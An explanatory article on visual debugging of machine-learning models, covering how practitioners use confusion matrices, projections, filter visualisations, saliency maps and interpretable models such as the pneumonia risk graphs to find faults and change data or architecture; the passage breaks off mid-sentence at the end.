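# Debugging machine-learning models through visualisation: how people's knowledge changes training data and architecture

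## How a person, a picture and a model form a loop

Debugging a machine-learning model through visualisation means looking for its faults in interactive pictures and then changing the model, or the data it learns from, to remove them. Each picture, called a view, may show data, predictions, the model's internal activity or the history of its training. A practitioner, the person who builds or maintains the model, usually does this work. Sometimes a domain expert helps, such as a doctor who knows the scans that a model sorts but doesn't need to know any machine learning.

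A programmer can find a mistake in ordinary software by reading the code. A trained model gets most of its behaviour from numbers, often millions of them, that no person wrote and that mean little to someone reading them. So the practitioner works in a loop of inspecting the model through visualisations, recognising a fault, changing something, retraining, and measuring again.

### What an image classifier learns

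*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents a teaching tool built around a model small enough to draw in full. The model, Tiny VGG, sorts colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes: lifeboat, ladybug, bell pepper, pizza, school bus, koala, espresso, red panda, orange and sports car. It is a convolutional neural network, for years the standard design for image recognition. Its accuracy, the share of photographs it classifies correctly, is a poor 70.8%, which leaves plenty of faults to find.

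A neural network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer does this with filters. A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of numbers, its weights, that slides across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. The result is an activation, the output of one unit of the network for a given input, and the grid of results from all positions is an activation map. Activations are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in early layers respond to simple features such as edges, while those in later layers respond to more complex ones such as car headlights.

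Next comes ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which turns every negative activation into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). This sounds trivial, but a stack of layers with no such non-linear step could compute nothing that a single layer could not. Pooling then shrinks each map, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small window. After four convolutional layers and two rounds of pooling, Tiny VGG has turned the photograph into ten maps of 13 by 13 values, or 1,690 numbers. The output layer combines them into one score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one:

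p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

The weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them using labelled examples, which are photographs paired with the right answer. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses cross-entropy, a common choice for image classification. For one image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class. If a photograph shows a cup of espresso and the model gives "espresso" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, but at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3.

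An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The step size η is called the learning rate. An epoch is one complete pass through the training examples. Zeiler and Fergus had 1.3 million images and updated the weights after every 128, so each epoch took roughly 10,000 updates. They stopped after 70 epochs, which took around 12 days on a single graphics card. Training has converged when further training no longer lowers the loss, and faster convergence means reaching that point in fewer epochs. Parts of a network can converge at different times. In Zeiler and Fergus's model, the lower layers converged within a few epochs, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

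The learning rate, the number of layers and the size of the filters are hyperparameters, settings that a person (or a search program) chooses before training starts. A practitioner who finds a fault almost always changes training conditions such as these and retrains the model to get new weights, rather than editing the faulty weights directly.

### Why practitioners keep three sets of examples

A network with enough weights can fit its training images nearly perfectly and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Practitioners therefore hold some images back. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure the final version once. Tiny VGG's ten classes come from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of 200 classes. *CNN 101* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the teaching tool, reports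 that Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

A separate test set is needed because the validation set is used to choose the model. If someone trains fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score partly reflects the model's quality and partly luck, and only fresh images can separate the two. Visual debugging makes the problem worse. A practitioner who studies the misclassified photographs one by one and then adapts the model to them is fitting the model to those photographs by hand. If they came from the test set, the test score no longer estimates how the model will do on new images.

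People do not always distinguish carefully between test and validation accuracy. *CNN 101* reports Tiny VGG's 70.8% as accuracy on the test set, while *CNN Explainer* reports it as accuracy on the validation set. This does no harm in a teaching tool, but it would matter a good deal for a claim that some repair had raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.8%.

### Why an accuracy figure leaves the repair open

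Suppose a practitioner wants to improve Tiny VGG, which classifies 70.8% of its 500 validation images correctly, or 354, and gets 146 wrong. If the ten classes have 50 images each, the errors could be spread across all of them at about 15 per class, or they could fall almost entirely in three classes, with the other seven close to perfect. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the repairs would have little in common. A larger network might help in the first case, while the second looks more like bad data for three classes.

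Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) describe this in terms of information theory in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. A statistic reduces many predictions to one or a few values, which leaves the developer unsure "what needs to be changed, and if so, change to what". A picture discards less information, and in a different way. It takes about as much effort to read as a statistic and much less than the raw data.

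This argument is theoretical and does not measure whether people with pictures choose better repairs. An obvious reply is to compute more statistics. Ten accuracies, one per class, would distinguish the two cases above without a picture. The case for views is strongest for faults that nobody had thought to compute a number for. Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015), in *ModelTracker*, raised the more practical problem that people usually have to stop building the model to analyse its errors. Their display showed performance on individual examples in the same picture as the information from the usual summaries, so a developer could go straight from a score to the examples behind it.

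### One turn of the loop

The practitioner first evaluates Tiny VGG by running it on the validation images and recording a predicted class and ten probabilities for each. The software can also save the activations in every layer, or log the loss after each epoch during training. Xing and colleagues surveyed 184 papers from the main visualisation conference between 2016 and 2025. They found 118 workflows in which people steered a model's development, and in 95 of these the views used output from model evaluation.

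The software then draws the records. A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how often the model predicted each class. A projection is a two-dimensional map that shows every image as a dot and is meant to place similar images close together. Much of this is plain, and 69% of the papers that Xing and colleagues surveyed used common statistical charts, but interaction adds a lot. In 90% of the papers people could select items in the view, and in about two thirds they could call up details about their selection.

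Say the confusion matrix shows that the model took 20 of the 50 oranges for bell peppers. The practitioner clicks on that cell and 20 photographs appear. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, a review of 52 papers, describe a useful distinction at this point between a finding, which is a pattern visible in the picture, and an insight, which the analyst reaches by applying prior knowledge to it. The finding here is the crowded cell. Several insights could go with it:

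- Some of the "oranges" are orange-coloured peppers under the wrong label. Wrong labels in a data set are label noise.
- Most of the 20 show peeled fruit, and the training set has hardly any. Peeled oranges are then a slice, a subset of examples that share a describable property, on which the model does badly.
- The oranges lie on kitchen counters, and in the training set it was mostly peppers that did. The counter has become a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real task.
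- A processing step has stripped out the colour before the images reach the model.

Looking at 20 photographs may not settle which of these is right, and more than one could be, so the practitioner still has only a hypothesis. The interviews behind *VibE* (2025), a tool for analysing the errors of vision models, suggest that developers typically then adjust the model, the data or the metrics and test whether performance improves. According to the interviews, developers also need other images with the same property to check whether a suspected cause holds beyond the few on the screen, but often nobody has annotated that property, such as whether an orange is peeled.

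After the change, the person retrains the model and measures it again on the same validation images. It helps to check the whole matrix, because a change that corrects errors on oranges may introduce errors on peppers. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with identical settings can end at somewhat different accuracies, and a half-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of improvement. The loop is closed when something a person learned from a view has led to a change in the model or its data. Many papers stop earlier, and only 19 of the 52 that Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed described how a change affected the model.

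### Where the change goes in

Each of the four explanations for the oranges suggests something the practitioner can change. People address label noise, missing slices and spurious cues mostly by changing the training data. They correct labels, collect or remove examples, or sample rare classes more often so that common ones do not dominate training.

The lost colour is a matter of preprocessing, which covers everything done to an example between its raw form and the model's first layer. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, resized every photograph, cropped it to its centre and subtracted the average image. Which changes help depends on the task, and Subramonyam and Hullman mention a case where the change was to switch the input images *to* greyscale. With older kinds of model, people also had to choose the features, the measured properties that the model uses. Deep networks compute their own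 features, so research has shifted away from choosing them. In *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020) counted 31 papers on improving data quality and 6 on improving features.

People can also change the architecture and the training settings, such as the layers, filters or learning rate. None of the orange hypotheses leads to such a change, but a different view might have. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, redesigned the first layers of a leading network after looking at its filters. In the 118 development workflows that Xing and colleagues identified, people adjusted hyperparameters in 39, features in 28, the selection of samples in 25 and the data themselves in 20. Changes to the architecture were less common, at 9% of all papers. In 23 papers, the person studied the views and then wrote code or edited files outside the visual tool,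 which makes it harder to trace a change back to the picture that prompted it.

### Understanding, diagnosis and refinement

*Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) sorts people's reasons for opening a view into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Understanding means learning why a model behaves as it does and why two models differ. Diagnosis means finding out why training failed to converge or fell short of acceptable performance. Refinement means using what the expert has learned to improve the model. For example, noticing that Tiny VGG relies on colour to recognise an orange is understanding, tracing the 20 errors to bad labels is diagnosis, and fixing the labels and retraining is refinement.

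Only refinement closes the loop, and much of the research stops short of it or never aimed for it. *CNN Explainer* is for students, and its users do not change the model's weights. Liu and colleagues observed in 2017 that most recent work aimed at understanding, with only initial attempts at diagnosis and refinement. By 2020 the balance was more even. Yuan and colleagues, who call refinement "steering", counted 30 papers on understanding, 19 on diagnosis and 29 on steering. Xing and colleagues still found that 28 of their 184 papers explained models without reporting that anyone acted on the explanations, though someone may have used them later to improve a model.

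### Where the practice came from

The idea of a loop between person, picture and model comes partly from impatience with slow iteration. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes machine-learning practitioners who were grouping proteins for a team of biochemists. The practitioners would compute a grouping and call a meeting, the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, and everyone would wait for the next meeting to see the new result. The practitioners eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting. Fails and Olsen had already named this style of work in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). In their system, Crayons, a user with no training in the field painted over parts of an image to mark foreground and background, immediately saw how the model divided the rest, and painted again where it was wrong.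 Most users said they concentrated on the parts the model got wrong.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set up a centre for visual analytics in 2004, under the leadership of the US Department of Homeland Security (Wong, Rose and colleagues, 2006, *Walking the Path*). A year later, a panel led by the centre defined the field as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". This kind of reasoning can also be applied to machine-learning models. An early drawing that Liu and colleagues reproduce shows a network that sorts points in a head scan into brain and not brain, with thicker lines for more important connections. Such diagrams worked for a few dozen neurons but became too tangled with more.

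For convolutional networks, the turning point was Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper. They complained that without an understanding of how these networks operate, building better ones comes down to trial and error. Their method set every activation in a layer to zero except one, then ran the network's operations in reverse to recover the pattern of pixels responsible for it. They used the resulting pictures in a "diagnostic role". Hohman, Kahng and colleagues note in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) that the paper often gets the credit for making visualisation popular among machine-learning researchers, although work on drawing neural networks is much older.

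The two traditions fit together imperfectly because they work at different speeds. Crayons showed a new result after each brushstroke, while Zeiler and Fergus waited 12 days for their network to train, a pace closer to that of the biochemists and their meetings. Language models have since widened the gap. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, feature in about a fifth of the papers that Xing and colleagues surveyed. In some of those papers, the user rewords the instructions to a finished model and gets a quick response without retraining it.

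## What the views show and how they can mislead

A view leaves out most of the data. Tiny VGG computes tens of thousands of activations for each photograph, too many to show for all the validation photographs at once. Each kind of view keeps a different part of the data, so it helps find some faults but not others. Some views also add patterns that are not in the data.

### Predictions sorted by score

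Suppose a model sorts web pages into recipes and everything else. It gives each page a score between 0 and 1, and any page above 0.5 counts as a recipe. The software can place every page along a line by its score and colour it by its true label, so that errors appear as dots of the wrong colour. An error at 0.52 is a near miss. One at 0.98 is worth opening, because either the label is wrong or the page contains something the model never learned to handle.

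ModelTracker, a display by Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, arranges examples by score and lets people analyse errors while they build a model. In a controlled experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools and built models that were no worse, which is stronger evidence that the display is convenient than that it improves models.

A single line gets awkward with many classes or several models. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool from Uber that draws a small scatterplot for each class and each pair of models. Each dot is one example, placed horizontally by one model's score for the class and vertically by the other's. A score is plotted as positive if the model chose that class and negative if it chose another. Suppose two models classify passages of horror fiction by which of three authors wrote them. If one gives Lovecraft 0.8 and chooses him, while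 the other gives him 0.1 and chooses Poe, the dot in the Lovecraft plot lands at (0.8, −0.1), in the lower right quadrant. Dots in the lower right and upper left quadrants are disagreements, and their colour shows whether Lovecraft was the real author.

In a case study on this task, a data scientist selected passages that one of the two best models had confidently but wrongly attributed to Lovecraft. The most frequent word in them was "old", which is also common in Lovecraft's own passages. The word may have caused the errors, though Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation found this way may not be causal. They tested Manifold through case studies and users' comments, which can't show whether it helps people find more faults.

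The same plot also works for models that predict numbers, but then the distance from the centre is the size of the error. Dots near the centre are the best predictions, whereas in the author task they were the ones with low scores. A reader could miss this change because the shape of the plot doesn't show it.

### Errors among unlabelled examples

A display coloured by true labels reveals errors only on examples that someone has labelled. Practitioners often have many more unlabelled examples, and they commonly choose which to label next by uncertainty sampling, which picks those with scores closest to the threshold. This misses examples on which the model is confidently wrong.

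Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019), in *AnchorViz*, let people look for such errors using their own knowledge of the subject. The user places anchors on a ring, each of which stands for a concept such as restaurant menus and consists of example pages or a list of keywords. The software measures how similar each page is to each anchor and computes where to put the page:

position of page i = Σ_k [v_k(i) / Σ_j v_j(i)] × V_k

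Here v_k(i) is the similarity of page i to anchor k, and V_k = (r cos θ_k, r sin θ_k) is the anchor's position on a ring of radius r. Colours show the model's predictions, so a page predicted to be a recipe is easy to spot in the middle of the restaurant menus.

The formula places a page by the relative sizes of its similarities to the anchors, so very different pages can land at the same point. With one anchor at the right of a ring of radius 1 and another at the top, a page with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 lands at (0.75, 0.25), and so does a page with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02, which has little to do with either concept. If the anchors are on opposite sides of the ring, a page that strongly resembles both lands in the centre, along with the pages that resemble neither. Most participants in the first user study chose roughly this arrangement, with anchors for recipes on one side and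 anchors for other pages opposite them.

That study had 16 participants, all from a large software company. They spent about 20 minutes searching 3,691 unlabelled pages, 943 of which a deliberately weakened recipe classifier had got wrong. Each person found 41 errors on average. Suh and colleagues were most interested in "feature blindness" errors, which remain even after the model trains on the misclassified example, because none of the model's features can capture the difference. Of the pages picked by uncertainty sampling, 47.8% were errors, but only 8.7% were blindness errors. All but one of the participants found both errors overall and blindness errors at a higher rate than any of the sampling algorithms.

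It is less clear that the errors people found were more useful for training. When Suh and colleagues added the errors each person found to the training set, using a fixed and fuller set of features, test accuracy rose for everyone, and by more than it did with uncertainty sampling. But only three of the 16 people found errors that raised accuracy more than random sampling did.

In the second study, 14 people each built two classifiers from scratch, one for posts about cars and one for posts about gun politics. They had 20 minutes for each, and used AnchorViz for one and uncertainty sampling with keyword search for the other.

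| Topic | Tool | Labels given | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | AnchorViz | 25.3 | 79% |
| Cars | Uncertainty sampling and search | 36.3 | 79% |
| Guns | AnchorViz | 27.0 | 69% |
| Guns | Uncertainty sampling and search | 48.3 | 68% |

People using AnchorViz reached about the same accuracy with fewer labels, but took the same amount of time. The sample was small, and Suh and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The labels were no better, since models trained on them with standard word features did slightly worse than models trained on the larger sets from uncertainty sampling. The features people wrote while using AnchorViz seem to have made up for this, at least for guns. Eight of the 14 participants preferred AnchorViz, and two preferred the alternative.

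In *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples where and how*, Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023) ran a similar test with video. Their system, Sprite, has a timeline of a model's scores for each frame and a scatterplot of one model's scores against another's. If a classifier finds no worker in a frame but a separate detector does, at least one of the two models is wrong.

Twenty people looked for model errors in footage of a hospital construction site. Ten had a query language, with a researcher on hand to help write the queries, and ten had the query language and the views. Song and colleagues sorted the likely causes of error into 11 patterns, such as motion blur. The group with the views collected more images per pattern on average, with 20.3 against 6.4 for the classifier and 32.5 against 14.5 for the detector. People with the views also found some rare patterns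 that nobody in the other group found.

The differences are large, but the significance tests covered only the participants' ratings of workload and usability. The image counts probably exaggerate the benefit, because neighbouring video frames look almost the same and Song and colleagues suspect that the timeline helped people collect runs of similar images. Nobody retrained a model on these images, so the study doesn't show whether finding the errors leads to a better model.

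### Confusion matrices and the order of their rows

A confusion matrix drops the scores and keeps only counts, so it is compact enough to show many classes, but the order of the classes matters a lot. The invented matrix below covers six of Tiny VGG's classes in alphabetical order, with 50 photographs of each. Rows are true classes and columns are predictions.

| | Bell pepper | Koala | Lifeboat | Orange | Red panda | School bus |
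|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bell pepper** | 38 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| **Koala** | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Lifeboat** | 0 | 0 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| **Orange** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| **Red panda** | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| **School bus** | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The errors look scattered. To reorder the matrix, add up the confusions in both directions for each pair of classes. Oranges and bell peppers have 31, koalas and red pandas 22, and lifeboats and school buses 14, while no other pair has more than 5. Now put the members of each of these pairs next to each other, using the same order for rows and columns:

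| | Bell pepper | Orange | Koala | Red panda | Lifeboat | School bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bell pepper** | 38 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Orange** | 20 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Koala** | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Red panda** | 0 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lifeboat** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 8 |
| **School bus** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 43 |

Of the 77 errors, 67 are now in three blocks along the diagonal. The model puts 98 of the 100 peppers and oranges in the food block, so it recognises food well but has trouble telling the two kinds apart. The five lifeboats it mistook for oranges are now easy to spot too. Lifeboats are often orange, so the model may rely too much on colour.

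Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, reordered the classes in confusion matrices for networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They consistently found two large blocks that held more than 98% of the errors, one for natural things such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles. Smaller blocks within these held most of the confusions. Their tool, Blocks, orders the classes by an existing hierarchy of concepts if there is one, and otherwise lets the user run a reordering algorithm on the whole matrix or on one block at a time.

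At this size a cell may be a single pixel, so the colours need care. Blocks leaves out the diagonal, because the many correct answers there would obscure the errors. It can also use a logarithmic colour scale to make rare confusions visible, and draw a faint halo around each non-zero cell. These choices make errors easier to find but make it harder to judge how many there are, and Alsallakh and colleagues note that halos can shade empty cells. Because a reordering algorithm is designed to reveal blocks, it may also form some from chance confusions when errors are few.

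### Projections and clusters that are not there

A projection can show similarities between individual examples that a table of classes does not show. Practitioners often project a layer's activations to see whether the layer separates the classes, and compare projections across layers or stages of training. Alsallakh and colleagues mention that projections can also show subclasses, such as red and green peppers under one label.

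Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots the data along these two. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original measurements, and the weights are called loadings. If two groups differ only in a direction that PCA leaves out, their points overlap in the plot.

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, concentrates on keeping neighbours together. It first converts distances in the original data into a probability p_ij for each pair of items, which is high for close neighbours. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each item. On the map, the corresponding probability q_ij is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between the two dots. The algorithm then moves the dots around to reduce

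cost = Σ p_ij × log(p_ij / q_ij)

A pair with a high p_ij and a low q_ij adds a lot to this cost function, so t-SNE tends to keep neighbours close together. Pairs with a low p_ij have far less influence, so the gap between two distant clusters on the map is a poor measure of how different they are. The algorithm also adjusts the distance that counts as "close" for each item so that all have about the same number of neighbours, which can make a tight group and a loose one look equally large.

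Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat map. At most three points on a flat sheet can all be the same distance from one another. If each value in Tiny VGG's last activation maps is treated as a dimension, all ten classes could be equally far apart. Any flat map of them would then make some pairs look more alike than others.

t-SNE can also draw clusters where the data have none. With a low perplexity, each item is tied to only a handful of neighbours, and small accidental groupings in random data can come out as neat islands. A practitioner who takes such an island for a slice may spend a day collecting examples for a problem that doesn't exist. It helps to rerun the projection with other perplexities and random starting positions, and to check in the original data whether the items really are close. Opening the examples is a good test too, though people can usually find something that a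 dozen photographs have in common.

### Pictures of what a filter responds to

The views so far treat the network mostly from the outside. Deconvolution, the method by which Zeiler and Fergus traced a single activation back to the pixels, shows what a filter inside it has learned. The software repeats three steps for each layer on the way down:

1. **Unpool.** During pooling, the software recorded the position of each window's largest value in a "switch". If a window held 1, 5, 3 and 2, with the 5 at the top right, the reverse step puts the reconstructed value at the top right and zeros in the other three places.
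2. **Rectify.** The software sets negative values to zero, because the activations it is trying to reconstruct can't be negative.
3. **Filter.** The software applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value back over the patch that produced it, in proportion to the filter's weights.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each filter and put the results beside the original image patches. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces, and the fifth to whole objects. The nine patches for one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. A practitioner who found such a filter in an animal classifier would have reason to suspect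 that the classifier was relying on a spurious cue.

Each reconstruction and its switches come from a particular photograph, so the result always looks something like a piece of that photograph. Nine strong examples may also mislead viewers about what the filter does with other images. Another method, activation maximisation, synthesises an image that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible, without needing a photograph. Early versions often produced unrecognisable images. Researchers improved them by requiring the image to look natural, but some of what the viewer sees then comes from that requirement rather than the network.

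### Saliency maps and what a prediction depends on

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a prediction. One common method computes how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score of a class, and colours the pixels accordingly. The map is faithful if the marked parts are the ones the model used.

A map that shows how slight changes to each pixel affect the output can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose a unit computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from a pixel value x. Its output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. Around x = 2 the output is flat, so a slight change to the pixel has no effect and the map leaves it dark, even though removing the pixel (setting x to 0) would return the output to 0. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) cites critics who consider such explanations fragile, easy to manipulate and misleading, and adds that these explanations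 give little guidance on how to change an architecture.

Covering part of the image is a more direct test. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the model's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the photograph was still visible, the model predicted "tennis ball". A filter's activity also fell when the square covered the region shown in its deconvolution picture, which suggests the picture correctly showed what activated the filter.

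The same experiment shows why a correct picture of a filter may be a poor explanation of a prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter in the fifth layer responded to lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest filter responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on the dog. Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares can also mislead, because the resulting image is unlike anything in the training set, and some of the drop in probability may come from that difference.

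### Weights, gradients and activations over training

The simplest view of training plots the loss after each epoch. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting. If neither falls, the curves don't show which part of the network has stopped learning, so the practitioner has to look at individual layers.

Backpropagation computes the gradients of early layers by multiplying terms from all the layers above. If each of ten layers halves the gradient, only about a thousandth is left at the bottom, and the lowest layers hardly learn. If each doubles it, the gradient grows about a thousandfold and training may become unstable. A plot of gradient size by layer shows either problem. Histograms of activations can show a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every example and has stopped learning because its gradient is also zero.

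Spinner and colleagues built iNNspector, which saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training for later inspection. With each checkpoint, it stores the weights and a sample of test images with their labels, the model's predictions and the activations in every layer. It does not store gradients, so a practitioner would have to infer an exploding gradient from weights that have moved far from their starting values. For 18 small models trained on handwritten digits, with 11 checkpoints each, the files took up about 70 gigabytes. For larger models, the tool may need to recompute activations on demand instead of storing them.

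In iNNspector, the user starts from a family tree of model versions, opens one to see its layers, and can go down to single neurons and weights. The tool colours parts of the network by statistics such as the variance or skew of their values, to direct the user's attention. In one prepared example, a model that generates images had two layers with strongly skewed activations. A histogram showed that all the values were positive, and the layer diagram showed that the cause was a ReLU left in by mistake.

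Spinner and colleagues tested iNNspector with four people in sessions of about two hours, explaining the interface and helping when asked. All four completed the first two tasks in 22 to 40 minutes. On the task with the stray ReLU, the participants found the difference between the faulty and corrected models but saw no major improvement in the results. Two of the four had taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool, and nobody tried the same tasks with a different tool. The results are encouraging about usability, but they can't show that iNNspector helps people debug faster or better than existing software.

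Changes in the pictures during training can also mislead. Zeiler and Fergus drew the strongest activation of each filter at eight points in training, and some of the pictures changed abruptly. This happened when a different training image began to produce the strongest activation, which a small change in the weights can cause. An abrupt change therefore does not mean that the filter suddenly learned something new.

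### Readers who do not know the method

People can misread even a well-made view if they don't know how the software computed it. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "model literacy" to mean a person's knowledge of the analysis method behind a picture, such as PCA or t-SNE. They gave university students 35 multiple-choice questions on scatterplots of a wine data set and analysed 44 sets of answers. The students got 97% right on plain scatterplot reading, but 58% and 57% respectively on questions that asked them to draw conclusions from PCA and t-SNE plots. One question tested whether students would mistake distance on a t-SNE map for distance in the data, by marking two wines on the map and asking what followed about the distance between them.

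Students who knew more about a method also read its plots better, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. This doesn't prove that teaching people the method would improve their reading, since more able or more careful students might do well on both. Only five questions measured knowledge of each method, and the five on PCA were not very consistent. Students also answered these questions just before reading the plots, which may have reminded them of what to look for. Students who knew more were no faster, and those who knew more about PCA took longer over its plots.

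AnchorViz users had similar misunderstandings. One participant added more pages to an anchor to make it stronger, but the extra words probably made the concept broader. Another placed two anchors on top of each other to merge their concepts, but this only increased their pull. Suh and colleagues switched to keyword anchors for the second study because people can work out the pull of a keyword anchor by counting words. However, users could no longer easily pull aside pages in foreign languages by making an anchor from a few example pages.

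## What knowledge people add and how it is drawn out of them

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of their programs learned if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, points out that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that lowered their risk.

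The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the researchers assumed these had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more aggressive care, which would make their risk look lower than it is.

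Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that people can read as a set of pictures:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which separate contributions add up. Each f_j is a graph of how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features. With 46 features and 10 pairs, the whole model can be shown in 56 pictures. It was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor.

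The asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. A person can correct this without retraining the model, by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The test score can't show whether the correction is right, because the asthmatics in the test set received the same intensive care as those in the training set. A corrected model may well score slightly worse on them.

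Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-learning program of the 1990s had found no rule about chest pain, so nobody noticed that problem until the graphs showed it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Someone looking at the asthma graph needs domain knowledge about how dangerous asthma is and how hospitals treat it. Other graphs require knowledge of the data set. The heart rate graph looks odd because 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero. Whoever recorded the data used zero to mean "not measured" or "assumed normal". No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the flat stretch of the graph in that range is not based on any recorded heart rates.

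The researchers used their knowledge of machine learning to infer that their neural networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too. Such knowledge also helps people judge a repair. For instance, removing asthma from a network's inputs might not be enough if the network can partly infer it from wheezing, another of the 46 features. Tacit knowledge is harder to write down because it comes from building many models and remembering what tended to work. Caruana's warning that "most data has unexpected landmines" is a rare attempt to put some of it into words.

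Subramonyam and Hullman looked for these four kinds of knowledge in their review of 52 papers on visual tools. The table gives their counts and the step of the loop where each kind is most useful.

| Knowledge | What the person knows | Where it enters the loop | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | What the values and labels mean, which groups and examples matter | Inspecting the views, choosing which data to change | 14 |
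| Machine learning | How models work and how to read their statistics | Tracing a fault to its cause, choosing a repair | 11 |
| Domain | What good and bad behaviour look like, what an error would lead to | Recognising a fault, judging the repaired model | 8 |
| Tacit | Which architectures and settings have worked before | Deciding what to try first | 4 |

The counts are weak evidence of which kind of knowledge matters most, because almost none of the papers described the necessary knowledge explicitly, and Subramonyam and Hullman had to infer it from each tool's stated aims. The counts may also depend on whom the designers consulted. Machine-learning experts took part in the preparatory studies for 26 of the tools, and domain experts for only five.

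People can also use their knowledge to confirm that a model is working. In one paper, an analyst checked that a model distinguished black bears from brown bears by their colour, as a person would. People also need the skill to apply what they know. Ten papers assumed that users could diagnose a model, for example by removing parts of it to see what changes, and nine assumed that they could form and test hypotheses.

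### From the domain expert to the model builder

People who know that asthma is dangerous often can't change the model themselves, and the data scientists who can may not know about asthma. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed four data scientists who had built language models for specialised fields. The experts they worked with were busy, and one data scientist got barely an hour a week with them. To use the time well, the data scientists brought examples to discuss, often ones the model had got wrong. On a disaster-recovery project, one data scientist watched the experts label texts line by line. Another, who worked on legal texts, asked experts to make the smallest edit that would change a text's label, which showed which words mattered most.

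Park and colleagues built some of these habits into a tool called Ziva. It groups texts by their vocabulary and picks the one nearest the centre of each group, so that the expert sees a small but varied sample. The expert sorts the sample into topics and descriptions, such as "food" and "tasty", and then justifies the label of each text in one of five ways:

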